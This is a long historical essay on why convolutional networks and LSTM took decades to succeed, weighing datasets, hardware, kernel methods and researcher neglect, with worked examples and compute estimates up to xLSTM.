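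Even small datasets spread through computer networks. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, traces the habit of comparing methods on shared data partly to David Aha, a graduate student who put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download.

Data and compute are not independent causes. Web-scale data could not have existed without the hardware of its time, so it makes little sense to ask what would have happened if the data had come ten years earlier with hardware unchanged. Cheaper chips both lower the cost of training and increase the supply of data, and comparing dates cannot separate the two effects.

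Neural networks depended less on the web where someone could pay for data directly. Volunteers or employees can read newspaper articles into a microphone without the web, and chess players wrote down their games long before computers existed. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits DARPA, the US defence research agency, with the money and authority that made shared test data normal in AI. A funder could therefore have bought speech data earlier, but photographs of all kinds of things would have been very expensive to collect before the web supplied them.

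### The value of a small dataset

In *How small is big enough?*, the economists of science Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez (2025) studied CIFAR-10, a much smaller dataset than ImageNet. Students labelled its 60,000 tiny photographs by hand in 2008 at a summer school of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funded Hinton's circle. Yoshua Bengio told the economists that researchers had used CIFAR-10 to work out the tricks for training deeper networks that Krizhevsky then applied to ImageNet. Rob Fergus, another vision researcher, doubted that AlexNet would have happened without CIFAR-10, because ImageNet was too big for quick experiments. What worked on CIFAR-10 usually worked on ImageNet too, and *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that popular models rank in much the same order on the two datasets.

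Souza and colleagues also compared citations to 28,393 papers, adjusting for factors such as the number of authors and their company ties. Papers from 2010 to 2014 that named only CIFAR-10 had an estimated 197% more patent citations (a coefficient of 1.090 on the log scale) than papers that used neither CIFAR-10 nor ImageNet. For ImageNet papers, the figure was 161%. In citations by other researchers, CIFAR-10 papers led by 102% and ImageNet papers by 81%, and after 2014 only ImageNet papers kept a clear lead.

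The economists call their study primarily descriptive. Groups that chose CIFAR-10 early were often the ones working on neural networks, so their citations may be due to the method rather than the dataset. In the economists' survey, 76% of respondents called the dataset very or extremely important to deep learning, but all of them had cited CIFAR datasets, and fewer than one in ten people asked had replied. In the 2024 working version, Souza and colleagues also acknowledge a grant from CIFAR itself.

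CIFAR-10 is the clearest case of a useful dataset that could have come much earlier. Its 60,000 pictures take up 184 million bytes uncompressed, less than a third of a compact disc's capacity. Scanning that many prints at one a minute would have taken 1,000 hours. A laboratory could have made a similar dataset in the early 1990s. The most likely reason none did is that few people expected neural networks to work on photographs.

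Datasets also helped settle which methods researchers trusted. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher, says in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that without benchmarks such as ImageNet the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises Koch and Peterson's more critical argument that contests judged on accuracy alone suit deep networks, which reliably improve with size. They think this is partly why support vector machines and other rivals faded so quickly after about 2014. But the same kind of contest had favoured support vector machines in 2010 and 2011, before anyone entered a large network trained on graphics cards.

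## The years when kernel methods displaced neural networks

Support vector machines are the best-known kernel methods, which compare examples using a fixed similarity function and whose training problem has a single best solution. They came from the same Bell Laboratories group as the 1989 zip code network. By the late 1990s most machine learning researchers preferred them to neural networks, and they were used in the winning ImageNet entries of 2010 and 2011. The preference lasted until 2012. If it was a mistake, part of the delay came from researchers' choices rather than from limits on hardware or data.

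Guyon (2016) recalls in *Data Mining History* that she compared neural networks with older kernel methods in Paris in 1989. She then joined Larry Jackel's group at Bell Laboratories, where her colleagues included LeCun and Vladimir Vapnik, who had published a linear algorithm in 1982. Bernhard Boser, another member of the group, decided to program Vapnik's algorithm. In 1991 the kernel trick, which Guyon counts as her most important contribution, extended it beyond straight boundaries. The two methods also shared a test problem, as Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* illustrated his theory with zip codes.

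### How a support vector machine works

Suppose that each training example is a list of numbers x with a label y, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A linear classifier computes w·x + b, a weighted sum plus a constant, and goes by its sign. If one straight boundary separates the classes, many others do too, and they disagree about new examples. A support vector machine picks the boundary in the middle of the widest empty strip between the classes. To find it, the program makes

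½|w|²

as small as possible while keeping yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example i. The strip, called the margin, is 2/|w| wide, so the shortest w gives the widest margin. Only the examples on its edges, the support vectors, affect the result. When the classes overlap, the program lets some examples break the rule at a price that the user chooses.

In many problems, no straight boundary separates the classes. For example, if −2 and 2 belong to one class and 0 to the other, no single cut-off can separate the classes. Adding each number's square as a second coordinate gives the points (−2, 4), (2, 4) and (0, 0), which a horizontal line at height 2 separates. The classifier is 0.5x² − 1, and its margin is 4 wide.

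For images, the extra coordinates would be too numerous to write down. A 16-by-16 picture has 256 pixels and about 183 million different products of four pixels. The kernel trick avoids the list, because the calculation only needs the dot product of each pair of examples, and a kernel function K computes it from the original numbers. In the toy problem, K(x, z) = xz + x²z². For products of four pixels, K(x, z) = (x·z)⁴, which takes 256 multiplications for the dot product and two more for the power. The finished classifier is

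f(x) = b + Σ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x)

where the α values are learned and are zero for every example that is not a support vector. In the toy problem they are 1/16, 1/16 and 1/8, with b = −1, and the formula simplifies to 0.5x² − 1.

In a lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton describes a kernel machine both as a perceptron with a huge layer of fixed features and as a program that measures how similar a new example is to each training example and takes a weighted sum of the results. Either way, it has only one layer of learned weights, so unlike a deep network, it cannot learn features of features.

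Two people who train a support vector machine on the same data with the same settings get the same classifier. Training minimizes ½|w|², a bowl-shaped function, under linear constraints, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. A neural network gave a different result for each set of random starting weights, and its user had to choose the number of layers and units, the learning rate and when to stop training. Users of support vector machines still had to choose a kernel and a penalty for errors, but they had far fewer settings to search.

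People credited kernel methods with better theory than neural networks, but the lead was smaller than commonly believed. According to *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017), Vapnik's 1995 explanation was intuitive and did not guarantee anything about errors on new examples. The first rigorous guarantees for linear classifiers of this type came in 1998. Bartlett had already published a margin analysis for two-layer neural networks in 1996.

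### A close contest on digits

Researchers tested both kernel methods and neural networks on the MNIST digits. In 2003, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt collected the leading results in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* and added their own. Most of the researchers enlarged the training set with altered copies of the digits. The simpler alterations were affine, such as shifts, rotations and skews.

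| Method | Alterations | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, convolutional network | affine | 0.8% |
| Several LeNet-4 networks combined | affine | 0.7% |
| Virtual support vector machine | affine | 0.6% |
| Simard's convolutional network | affine | 0.6% |
| Simard's two-layer network | affine | 1.1% |
| Simard's two-layer network | elastic | 0.7% |
| Simard's convolutional network | elastic | 0.4% |

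With 10,000 test digits, 0.6% means 60 errors and 0.8% means 80. Chance can easily change the gap between two such counts by ten or more, so the first four rows are close to a tie. The network that clearly did best was trained with elastic distortions, and the comparison includes no support vector machine trained with them.

Accuracy on digits therefore cannot explain why researchers left neural networks. Simard and his colleagues at Microsoft thought people saw training a network as "arcane black magic", and that convolutional networks were unpopular with engineers because they were hard to program. LeCun's account of the 1980s also suggests that programming them was hard. In an interview with Mitchell for the podcast *Machine Learning*, he recalled that he and Léon Bottou spent about six months writing a network simulator from scratch, including a Lisp interpreter. Hinton thought LeCun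 was doing nothing when he continued this work in Toronto.

But neural networks did best on digits. Hinton says in his lecture that, except with convolutional networks, people could rarely get several hidden layers to do anything impressive, and that recurrent networks were the greatest disappointment. In his tutorial slides at the University of Toronto, he explains more bluntly that support vector machines "worked better". Convolutional networks also did poorly on larger and more complex pictures, according to Understanding AI.

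### Measuring the neglect

Neural network researchers had helped to found the conference on Neural Information Processing Systems. But in 2000 its organisers pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, according to Simard and colleagues. Papers whose titles mentioned support vector machines or Bayesian networks did better than average. Reviewers may have been prejudiced against the words, or the strongest researchers may have moved on and those still using the old label may have sent weaker papers. Anecdotes about rejected papers are even harder to interpret, since good conferences reject most submissions.

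Citation counts should be better evidence than stories, but the best-known study compares neural networks with symbolic AI, which programs explicit rules and logic. In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) searched Web of Science, found 106,278 publications on neural networks and 65,522 on symbolic AI, and tracked how often other publications cited each group over time. Neither search included support vector machines. The counts also covered every field in the database, so they included work that used neural networks without improving them, such as an engineer's forecasts of river levels. Counts that large could hide a decline among the few hundred people who developed learning methods.

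Neural networks were neglected mainly by the machine learning researchers who might have improved them, and were doing well in other fields. In 1997, Duin and de Ridder wrote in *Neural network experiences between perceptrons and support vectors* that pattern recognition researchers had finally accepted the method "after years of hesitation", and treated support vector machines as partly a product of the enthusiasm for neural networks. Psychologists kept using neural networks as models of the mind, and card companies used them to detect fraud.

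That group was small enough for individual decisions to matter. LeCun did not work on neural networks from 1996 to 2002, turning instead to image compression, according to *The Oral History of AI* from Edge AI and Vision Alliance. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, by LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, was his group's fullest account of convolutional networks and came out in 1998, during this period. Sutskever told Toronto Life that Hinton's laboratory had about ten students in the early 2000s and that they felt like outsiders.

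In 2004 CIFAR, the Canadian research institute, began a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Sandusky (2024) writes in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* that Hinton led it for ten years and that LeCun, Bengio and Andrew Ng were early members. Its first summer school, a week in Toronto in 2005, had 28 participants. The programme cost about $1 million a year for the whole group over ten years, which paid for research, meetings and a summer school. It brought together people who later developed pretraining and the techniques behind AlexNet.

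Sandusky's article appeared on CIFAR's own website, and CIFAR has an interest in this history. The programme was also not the only source of money. Slides for the University of Toronto's governing council credit both CIFAR and NSERC, Canada's main funder of science and engineering, with supporting the basic research from 1987 to 2017. CIFAR first supported Hinton in 1987, so his work had funding throughout the years when neural networks were supposedly neglected.

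### The bet of 1995

In 1995, Jackel and Vapnik made two written bets, which Hinton describes in *The ups and downs of back propagation*. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand in theory why large networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that they would not, on the condition that he would also win if he found the explanation himself. He also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks.

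Jackel lost the first bet and Vapnik the second. Researchers were still looking for the theory in 2017, when *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* called for more work on matching upper and lower bounds. But Microsoft's researchers were recommending convolutional networks in 2003, and Hinton's group never stopped using backpropagation. Hinton says the obstacle was practical, because the computers and datasets were too small. The bet also shows that in 1995 the head of a leading laboratory took it for granted that large networks worked and was arguing only about why, which later accounts of the networks' neglect tend to leave out.

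### Neglect as a cause of its own

Those who blame neglect for the delay can point to refinements that needed almost no compute. Dropout and shifted images would have helped the 1989 zip code network even on the workstation used to train it, and in 2010 many people still ignored the starting weights that LeCun's group had recommended in 1998. Only a few dozen people were working on the method, so perhaps nobody got round to trying these refinements or reading about them.

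Researchers were also slow to use graphics cards. Understanding AI reports that downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years, though these figures cover all of science and engineering, so they are weak evidence about neural networks in particular. After the 2009 speech experiments, Hinton told a thousand machine learning researchers to buy NVIDIA's cards, then asked the company for a free one and was refused. His advice suggests that most of his audience did not yet own the cards.

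The opposing view is that researchers in 1998 were sensible to choose kernel methods. Most of their datasets were small and noisy, and Hinton himself recommends support vector machines for such problems, where the main danger is mistaking noise for structure. Kernel methods also suited the computers of the time. A full table of similarities between training examples has 53 million entries for the 7,291 zip code digits, which a workstation could handle. For the 1.2 million pictures of the ImageNet contest, it would have 1.4 trillion. Practical programs do not store the whole table, but training with a general kernel still requires a great deal of computation as examples accumulate, while the computation for one pass through a neural network's training set grows only in proportion to the size of the set. The advantage was therefore bound to shift to neural networks as datasets grew and computers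 became more powerful.

On this view, even neural networks' reputation for black magic came from slow hardware. Simard and colleagues dropped momentum and several other special techniques because they did not help, and suggested that some of these had arisen to save computing time. Computers had become about 30 times faster in the eight years before their experiments, so a network that took a day to train in 2003 would have taken a month in 1995. Users who have time for only a few runs need tricks to get good results from them. Newcomers who do not know the tricks get bad results, which discourage others from working on the method.

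Japan is a rough test of how much research attention can achieve without fast computers. LeCun told Mitchell that when he searched the literature around 1980, almost the only current work on neural networks was Japanese, because a separate research community there had carried on after the West stopped. That community produced the layout of the convolutional network and Amari's early work on gradient descent, but no product or result that beat the alternatives. Researchers in document recognition, a second case, kept using neural networks through the 1990s and 2000s with commercial funding, but they did not progress from reading cheques to recognising photographs.

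### How many years attention could have saved

Neglect can explain only part of the delay before 2012, because the other ingredients, CUDA and ImageNet, were not available until 2007 and 2009.

| What more attention would have changed | Possible payoff | Years saved |
|---|---|---|
| Someone enters a large network in the first ImageNet contest | 2010 | 2 |
| Someone also collects the photographs a few years earlier | 2007 or 2008 | 4 or 5 |
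| Researchers also find ways to save compute earlier | about 2005 | 7 |

The first estimate assumes that somebody would also have found dropout, or another way to keep networks from memorising their training data, two years early. Experiments on a small network would have been enough to find one. The second estimate assumes that the photographs would have come from the web, which had enough of them by about 2005. Graphics cards in 2007 were a few times slower than those used to train AlexNet and had less memory, so training would have taken weeks instead of days.

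The third estimate is the most speculative. It assumes that a larger community would have cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.6 by 2005, which is half, on a multiplicative scale, of the 44-fold saving made between 2012 and 2019. Training AlexNet on a 2005 processor would then have taken about eighteen months instead of ten years, and perhaps a few months on a small cluster. But the researchers who made those later savings had graphics cards, and AlexNet's success had drawn many more people into the field.

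Only the first row measures a binding constraint in the strict sense, with the other ingredients arriving when they actually did. By that measure, a lack of people willing to try delayed convolutional networks by about two years, or three if we assume someone could have started on ImageNet as soon as it came out. Even a seven-year delay would be less than a third of their 23-year lag. In the late 1990s, hardly any laboratory could have afforded to train AlexNet, so more interest in neural networks could have produced better small networks but probably not the breakthrough on photographs.

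Researchers could narrow this range by training a large convolutional network on the ImageNet contest's pictures, using only refinements published before 2007. The experiment would be inexpensive, taking a few hours on a modern data-centre chip. If the network beat the 28.2% error rate of the 2010 winner, the field had the necessary ideas and lacked someone to combine them. Shrinking the network until it barely won would then show how much compute it needed, and therefore when a laboratory could first have afforded it. If the network lost at every size, the field lacked a necessary refinement, and more people running the known methods on graphics cards would not have helped.

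Archives could help show whether a larger number of researchers would have found that refinement sooner. Conference records from around 2000 could show whether reviewers scored neural network papers lower than other papers that were later cited as often, although a rejected paper has fewer chances to be cited. Logs of computer time would be better evidence, because researchers held back by a lack of compute should have been using all they could get. LeNet-5 used far less than that, but it is only one network.

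## Long short-term memory, from 1991 to speech and translation products

Sequence researchers understood the vanishing gradient problem by 1991 and had published a remedy, long short-term memory (LSTM), by 1997. But LSTM did not pay off until 2015, in Google's speech recognisers. By then researchers had added a third gate, changed the training procedure and stacked the cells in layers, so the 18-year lag covers several separate inventions.

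### Recurrent networks

An ordinary network takes an input of fixed size and keeps nothing from one input to the next. A recurrent network feeds the outputs of its hidden units back to them at the next step:

h(t) = tanh(W·x(t) + R·h(t−1) + b)

Here x(t) is the current item, such as ten milliseconds of sound, and h(t) is the list of hidden outputs. W and R are tables of weights, and b is a list of adjustable constants. Because h(t) depends on h(t−1), which depends on h(t−2), the hidden units can carry information from the start of a sentence to its end.

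Backpropagation through time trains the network by treating each time step as another layer and running backpropagation through all the layers. Schmidhuber traces networks with feedback to the Ising model, a physics model from the 1920s, but that model settles into a fixed state and does not learn or process sequences.

### The memory cell

In a unit with activation function f that feeds back to itself with weight w, the error signal keeps its size only if w × f′ is exactly 1. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, achieved this by making f linear and fixing w at 1, so that the unit holds its value.

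Hochreiter had tried such a unit in 1991, but by itself it worked only on simple problems. The same incoming weight had to let in the one item worth remembering and keep out everything after it, so training pushed the weight in opposite directions. The outgoing weight had a similar conflict. It had to deliver the stored value at the right moment without disturbing other units the rest of the time.

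Gates resolve both conflicts. A gate is a unit whose output lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies another signal. In slightly modernised notation, the 1997 cell works as follows:

- Input gate: i(t) = σ(weighted sum of the current input and the previous outputs)
- Output gate: o(t) = σ(another such sum)
- Candidate value: g(t) = tanh(a third such sum)
- Stored value: s(t) = s(t−1) + i(t)·g(t)
- Output: y(t) = o(t)·tanh(s(t))

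where σ is the sigmoid. Suppose that the input gate is 1 at the first step and the candidate is 0.8, so the cell stores 0.8. If the input gate then stays at 0 for 100 steps, the cell still holds 0.8. When the output gate opens fully, the cell outputs tanh(0.8), or 0.66. On the way back, the output curve multiplies the error signal by its slope of 0.56, and the 100 steps multiply it by 1¹⁰⁰, which is 1. In a plain recurrent unit with a factor of 0.9 per step, only 0.9¹⁰⁰ of the signal would survive, or about 1/38,000.

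An input gate never closes completely. If the gate stays at 0.01 and the candidate value is 0.5 at every step, 100 steps add 0.5 to the stored value. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reduced this drift by giving the input gates negative starting constants. With a constant of −3, a gate starts 5% open, and with −6 it starts 0.2% open.

They tested the cell only on artificial tasks. One was the earlier test of remembering a string's first symbol, which standard gradient training never learned with a gap of ten steps. LSTM always learned it with a gap of 100, after about 5,000 sequences. In another, the network read at least 1,000 pairs of numbers and had to add the two marked values. A network with 93 weights learned this from about 850,000 sequences.

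These tasks were harder than many earlier tests of long-term memory. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had found that drawing random weights until a network worked solved several published problems faster than the algorithms those problems were meant to showcase.

At six operations per weight for each step, the addition task requires about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP, which would take about a day and a half on the 1990 desktop used in the earlier estimates. A lack of computing power therefore did not delay the memory cell itself. Speech was on the paper's list of future work.

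### The forget gate

The 1997 LSTM cell can change its stored value only by adding to it. In an unbroken stream of data, the total can keep growing until it reaches the flat part of the output curve, where the cell is useless. This weakness did not appear in the original experiments because the program reset the network after every sequence.

Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, removed the resets from standard test problems and found that every algorithm failed, including LSTM. Their solution was a third gate, f(t), which multiplies the old value:

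s(t) = f(t)·s(t−1) + i(t)·g(t)

With this gate, LSTM solved the continuous versions easily. cybertronai's *continual-embedded-reber*, a hobbyist re-run, trained LSTM with and without the forget gate on an endless stream of artificial strings in which the second-to-last letter repeats an earlier one. Over five runs each, the network predicted that letter correctly an average of 99.7% of the time with the gate and 55% without it, which is close to guessing. Training both networks took about 14 seconds on a laptop.

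The network with the forget gate has about 1,000 weights and trained on about 150,000 symbols, so the 1990 desktop could have done the same calculation in about four minutes. The re-run used Adam, a rule for training steps from 2014, so training with the rule available in 2000 might have taken much longer. Even so, no one needed a faster computer to invent the forget gate, but someone had to notice the problem first.

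The new gate brings back some of the fading. If f stays at 0.9, a stored value of 0.8 falls to 0.00002 after 100 steps, and the error signal shrinks by the same factor of 38,000. A cell keeps a value for roughly 1/(1 − f) steps, which is ten steps at 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99. Unlike a plain recurrent network, an LSTM can learn to keep the gate near 1 until the stored value is no longer needed.

The forget gate's value, f, does not start near 1 by default. In *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015) point out that small random weights set f to about 0.5, which halves the signal at every step. They recommend adding a constant of 1 inside the gate, which raises f to 0.73. A memory of 100 steps would need a constant of about 4.6. Gers and colleagues had already suggested a positive constant in 2000, but Jozefowicz and colleagues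 found that many practitioners still had not heard of it in 2015.

### Making the network useful for speech

Graves, Eck and colleagues tried LSTM on spoken digits around 2004, as an alternative to the hidden Markov models that dominated speech recognition. A hidden Markov model represents speech as a chain of hidden states, each of which produces sounds with certain probabilities.

The 1997 method saved calculation by discarding any error signal that left a cell through its gates. In *Framewise Phoneme Classification with Bidirectional LSTM and Other Neural Network Architectures* (2005), Graves and Schmidhuber computed the full gradient instead. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had tried this and seen no significant benefit, but a full gradient made mistakes in the code easier to find, because programmers could check it by nudging each weight and measuring how the error changed.

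The other change was to run one set of cells forwards through each recording and another set backwards, because the sound of a letter depends partly on what comes next. On TIMIT, a standard collection of recorded English sentences, two-directional networks beat one-directional ones, and LSTM was faster and more accurate than plain recurrent networks.

These networks still needed a label for every ten-millisecond slice of sound. Someone had to decide where each sound in a word ended, although a recogniser only needs the order of the sounds. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Alex Graves and three colleagues introduced in 2006, removed the need for these labels. For each slice, the network outputs a probability for each sound and for a "blank". To get the answer, the program merges adjacent repeats of a sound and then deletes the blanks.

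Suppose that a recording has two slices and the right answer is the single sound A. The sequences A-A, A-blank and blank-A all give that answer. If the network assigns A a probability of 0.6 in the first slice and 0.5 in the second, with the rest on the blank, the total is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

Training raises this total without specifying where the network must place the sound. A real recording has far too many possible sequences to list, but the program can add up their probabilities slice by slice, using a method that users of hidden Markov models had known for decades. On TIMIT, CTC had an error rate of 30.5%, compared with 35.2% for a good hidden Markov model and 33.8% for an LSTM combined with one.

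The next large improvement came from deeper networks. Graves, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and Hinton stacked bidirectional LSTM layers in *Speech Recognition with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013), with each layer's output sequence serving as the next layer's input.

| Network | Weights | Error on TIMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers of plain recurrent units | 3.7 million | 37.6% |
| One LSTM layer | 3.8 million | 23.0% |
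| Three LSTM layers, one direction | 3.8 million | 19.6% |
| Three LSTM layers, both directions | 3.8 million | 18.6% |
| Five LSTM layers, both directions | 6.8 million | 18.4% |

The first four networks are almost the same size, so the differences in their error come from design. Replacing plain units with memory cells halved the error, and arranging the same number of weights in three layers instead of one cut it by another fifth. Adding a second network that predicted the next sound from the previous ones, and pretraining both, brought the error down to 17.7%, a record at the time.

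### Translation

CTC requires the output to follow the order of the input and be at most as long, which is reasonable for speech but not for translation. In 2014 Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le translated with two LSTM networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder read an English sentence and passed its final state to the decoder, which started from that state and produced the French sentence one word at a time.

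Five such systems working together scored 34.8 on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation overlaps with human ones. A conventional system that translated phrase by phrase scored 33.3. Each of the five had four layers and 384 million weights, and took ten days to train on eight GPUs. Simply feeding in the English words in reverse order had raised a single system's score from 25.9 to 30.6. This put the first English words right before the first French ones, so the error signal had fewer steps to cross.

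The encoder has to squeeze a sentence of any length into one list of numbers. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio removed this bottleneck the same year with attention. Their program keeps the encoder's output h(j) for every word j, and before producing each new word it computes a weighted average,

c = α₁h(1) + α₂h(2) + …

where a small network chooses the α values, which add up to 1. The decoder can thus draw mainly on the words it currently needs. In comparable networks with gated units, attention raised the BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8, and the scores no longer dropped sharply on long sentences.

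### The products of 2015 and 2016

Google put LSTM into its voicemail transcription in July 2015. Danko (2015), in *Neon prescription... or rather, New transcription for Google Voice*, reports 49% fewer errors. But the old system used Gaussian mixture models, a technique more than 30 years old that describes each sound with a set of bell curves. Other products had already switched to ordinary deep networks, so the figure compares LSTM with an outdated method.

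The new system also had much more data. Beaufays (2015), in *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription*, describes how users donated voicemails in bulk on the condition that nobody would listen to them. The team transcribed them with its improved recogniser, retrained it on the transcripts and repeated the process. This could reinforce mistakes. The recogniser sometimes mistook speech for background noise and skipped it, and retraining on the incomplete transcripts made it do so more often.

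In September 2015 Google announced LSTM networks trained with CTC for voice search and for dictation on Android phones. *Google voice search* (Sak, Senior and colleagues, 2015) reports that these networks were more accurate than the earlier deep networks, especially in noise, but gives no percentage. The networks processed speech in one direction only, because a live recogniser cannot wait for the end of the sentence. They still learned to delay their output by about 300 milliseconds, which let them use more of the speech that followed, and the team had to train them not to.

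Beaufays dates LSTM's first use in Android to May 2012, which would shorten the lag to 15 years. The date is probably a mistake. Sak and colleagues, including Beaufays, say that voice search adopted ordinary deep networks in 2012, and Vanhoucke (2012), in *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning*, connects deep learning with that summer's Android release.

Google did not name the hardware for either speech product in its announcements. In a 2014 paper, Haşim Sak, Andrew Senior and Françoise Beaufays reported training similar networks on clusters of ordinary processors, which they said were easier to program than GPUs. So the success of these speech products may have depended less on GPUs than AlexNet's did.

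Google's translation system of September 2016 needed more specialised hardware. It had eight LSTM layers in the encoder and eight in the decoder, with attention between them and residual connections within each stack. Training an English-French model took about six days on 96 NVIDIA K80 graphics cards. To translate, Google could use its tensor processing unit, a chip designed for neural networks that ran this model 3.4 times as fast as an ordinary processor.

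Google reported that its neural system made 60% fewer translation errors on average than its phrase-based system. Human raters scored translations of isolated, simple sentences, and the neural system closed 60% of the gap between the phrase-based system's scores and those of human translators. The figure does not mean that 60% of wrong words disappeared, and it is weak evidence of how well the system translated long documents.

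### How complete was the 1997 design?

Two studies from 2015 examined the parts of the modern LSTM cell. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, compared the cell with eight versions that each differed from it in one respect, on speech, handwriting and Bach chorales. They tried 200 random combinations of settings for each of the nine designs on each task, 5,400 runs in all, so that no design would do worse just because of a poorly chosen learning rate.

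None of the changes clearly improved the cell. Removing the forget gate or the output activation function hurt performance on all three tasks. Removing the input or output gate hurt performance on speech and handwriting but not on music. The 1997 design had included connections between the gates, which later versions dropped. Restoring them did not help, and it worsened the results on music.

Jozefowicz and colleagues searched more widely, using random mutations to generate 10,000 designs. They also removed one gate at a time. The last column of the table shows perplexity on newspaper text, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. Lower values are better.

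| Network | Arithmetic, accuracy | Nested tags, accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 29% | 32% | 97.7 |
| LSTM | 89% | 42% | 81.4 |
| LSTM without forget gate | 29% | 23% | 100.8 |
| LSTM without input gate | 75% | 41% | 85.1 |
| LSTM without output gate | 87% | 42% | 82.3 |
| LSTM with forget constant of 1 | 90% | 44% | 79.8 |
| Gated recurrent unit | 90% | 46% | 91.7 |

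The gated recurrent unit, from 2014, is a simpler cell than LSTM and uses one gate both to keep old information and to admit new information. LSTM without its forget gate did no better than a plain recurrent network on any of the three tasks. Jozefowicz and colleagues call the forget gate relatively unimportant for language. That fits their smaller models, but removing the gate from the larger ones shown here raised perplexity by almost a quarter.

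The search found no design that consistently beat both LSTM and the gated recurrent unit. It started from those two designs, and its best three all resembled the gated recurrent unit, so it could easily have missed something very different.

An LSTM may need only its forget gate. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate*, kept only that gate and reached 99% accuracy on MNIST digits, compared with 98.5% for a standard LSTM. With the pixels scrambled, their version scored 92.5% and the standard LSTM scored 91%.

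Careful starting weights can replace the gates on some tasks. In *A Simple Way to Initialize Recurrent Networks of Rectified Linear Units*, Le, Jaitly and Hinton (2015) started a plain recurrent network with each unit copying its own previous value. Each unit's connection to itself began at 1, the weight fixed in the 1991 work, but training could then change it. The network performed comparably to LSTM on four benchmarks, including speech and language modelling.

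The idea of carrying a value forward unchanged has held up well, but the rest of the 1997 cell was incomplete. The most important missing part came three years later. That accounts for only a sixth of the lag, so most of the delay must have other causes.

### What each addition was waiting for

| Addition | What it fixed | What it was waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate, 2000 | Stored values that grew without limit | An idea |
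| Full gradient, 2005 | Discarded error signals and code that was hard to check | Someone to adopt it |
| Two-directional reading, 2005 | Sounds that depend on later sounds | An idea borrowed from other recurrent networks |
| CTC, 2006 | The need to label every slice of sound | An idea |
| Deep stacks, 2013 | Layers that could learn only simple features | Compute, and someone to try it |
| Encoder and decoder, 2014 | Outputs in a different order from the input | Mostly compute |
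| Attention, 2014 | Long sentences squeezed into one list of numbers | An idea, once the encoder and decoder existed |

The ideas in this table took little computing to test on toy problems, but much more to test on real speech. Greff and colleagues' runs averaged 24 hours each on one processor. If that processor was about as fast as a typical one from 2010, the same run would have taken over eight months in 1997. Someone who could finish one experiment a year had little chance of discovering which additions helped.

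The products also needed more training speech than the laboratory tests did. TIMIT's training set, as Greff and colleagues used it, lasts about three hours. A Google keynote, *(Towards) next generation acoustic models for speech recognition*, lists a training set of 2,000 hours from voice searches. Training a network of 3.8 million weights on ten passes through that much speech would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a third of the total for training AlexNet. This would have taken one processor about 65 years in 1997, two years in 2005 and three months in 2010.

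By 2005, a company with a hundred machines could have trained such a network in little more than a week, if the work divided evenly. Data was also available. The Fisher collection, which the US defence research agency paid for, had about 2,000 hours of transcribed telephone calls by then. CTC followed in 2006, but an LSTM could also work without it, in combination with a hidden Markov model.

A lack of compute was probably the main obstacle to using LSTM for speech until about 2005, and after that the main obstacle was a shortage of people willing to try it on a large scale. The estimate includes the compute for one successful run but not for the failures before it, so a lack of compute may still explain a few of the ten years between 2005 and 2015.

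Translation had less room to arrive earlier. By Cireşan's measurements, a graphics card in 2010 was about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. At that ratio, eight cards running for ten days did as much work as one processor would in nine years. Google already had large collections of translated text in 2005, so getting the data earlier would not have helped much.

### xLSTM

The transformer replaced LSTM in most language systems after 2017, partly because it can process all the words of a training text at once. An LSTM's gates depend on the previous step's output, so it must process the words in order, which leaves much of a GPU idle. This wasn't a problem in 1997, when computers did most calculations one after another anyway.

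Hochreiter's group in Linz returned to the design in 2024 with xLSTM. One of its two types of cell stores a table of numbers instead of a single number:

C(t) = f(t)·C(t−1) + i(t)·v(t)k(t)ᵀ

Here v(t) is a list of numbers to remember and k(t) is a key, another list that serves as its address. Multiplying the table by a similar key later retrieves approximately the same v. The gates in this cell depend only on the current input, so a program can calculate many steps at once during training. The input gate is an exponential instead of a sigmoid, so it can exceed 1 and let an important new item outweigh everything already in the table. A separate running total keeps the output at a reasonable size.

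In 2025 the group trained a version with 7 billion weights on 2.3 trillion tokens, or word pieces, using 128 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. In a scaling study the same year, which covered models from 80 million to 7 billion weights, xLSTM compared well with transformers, and its advantage grew on longer texts. The equation for C(t) is still the forget-gate equation of 2000, with a table in place of the single stored value. Training at this size became practical because the group dropped the part of the 1997 design that fed the previous output back into the gates.

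## Neural language models, from 2003 to pretraining in 2018

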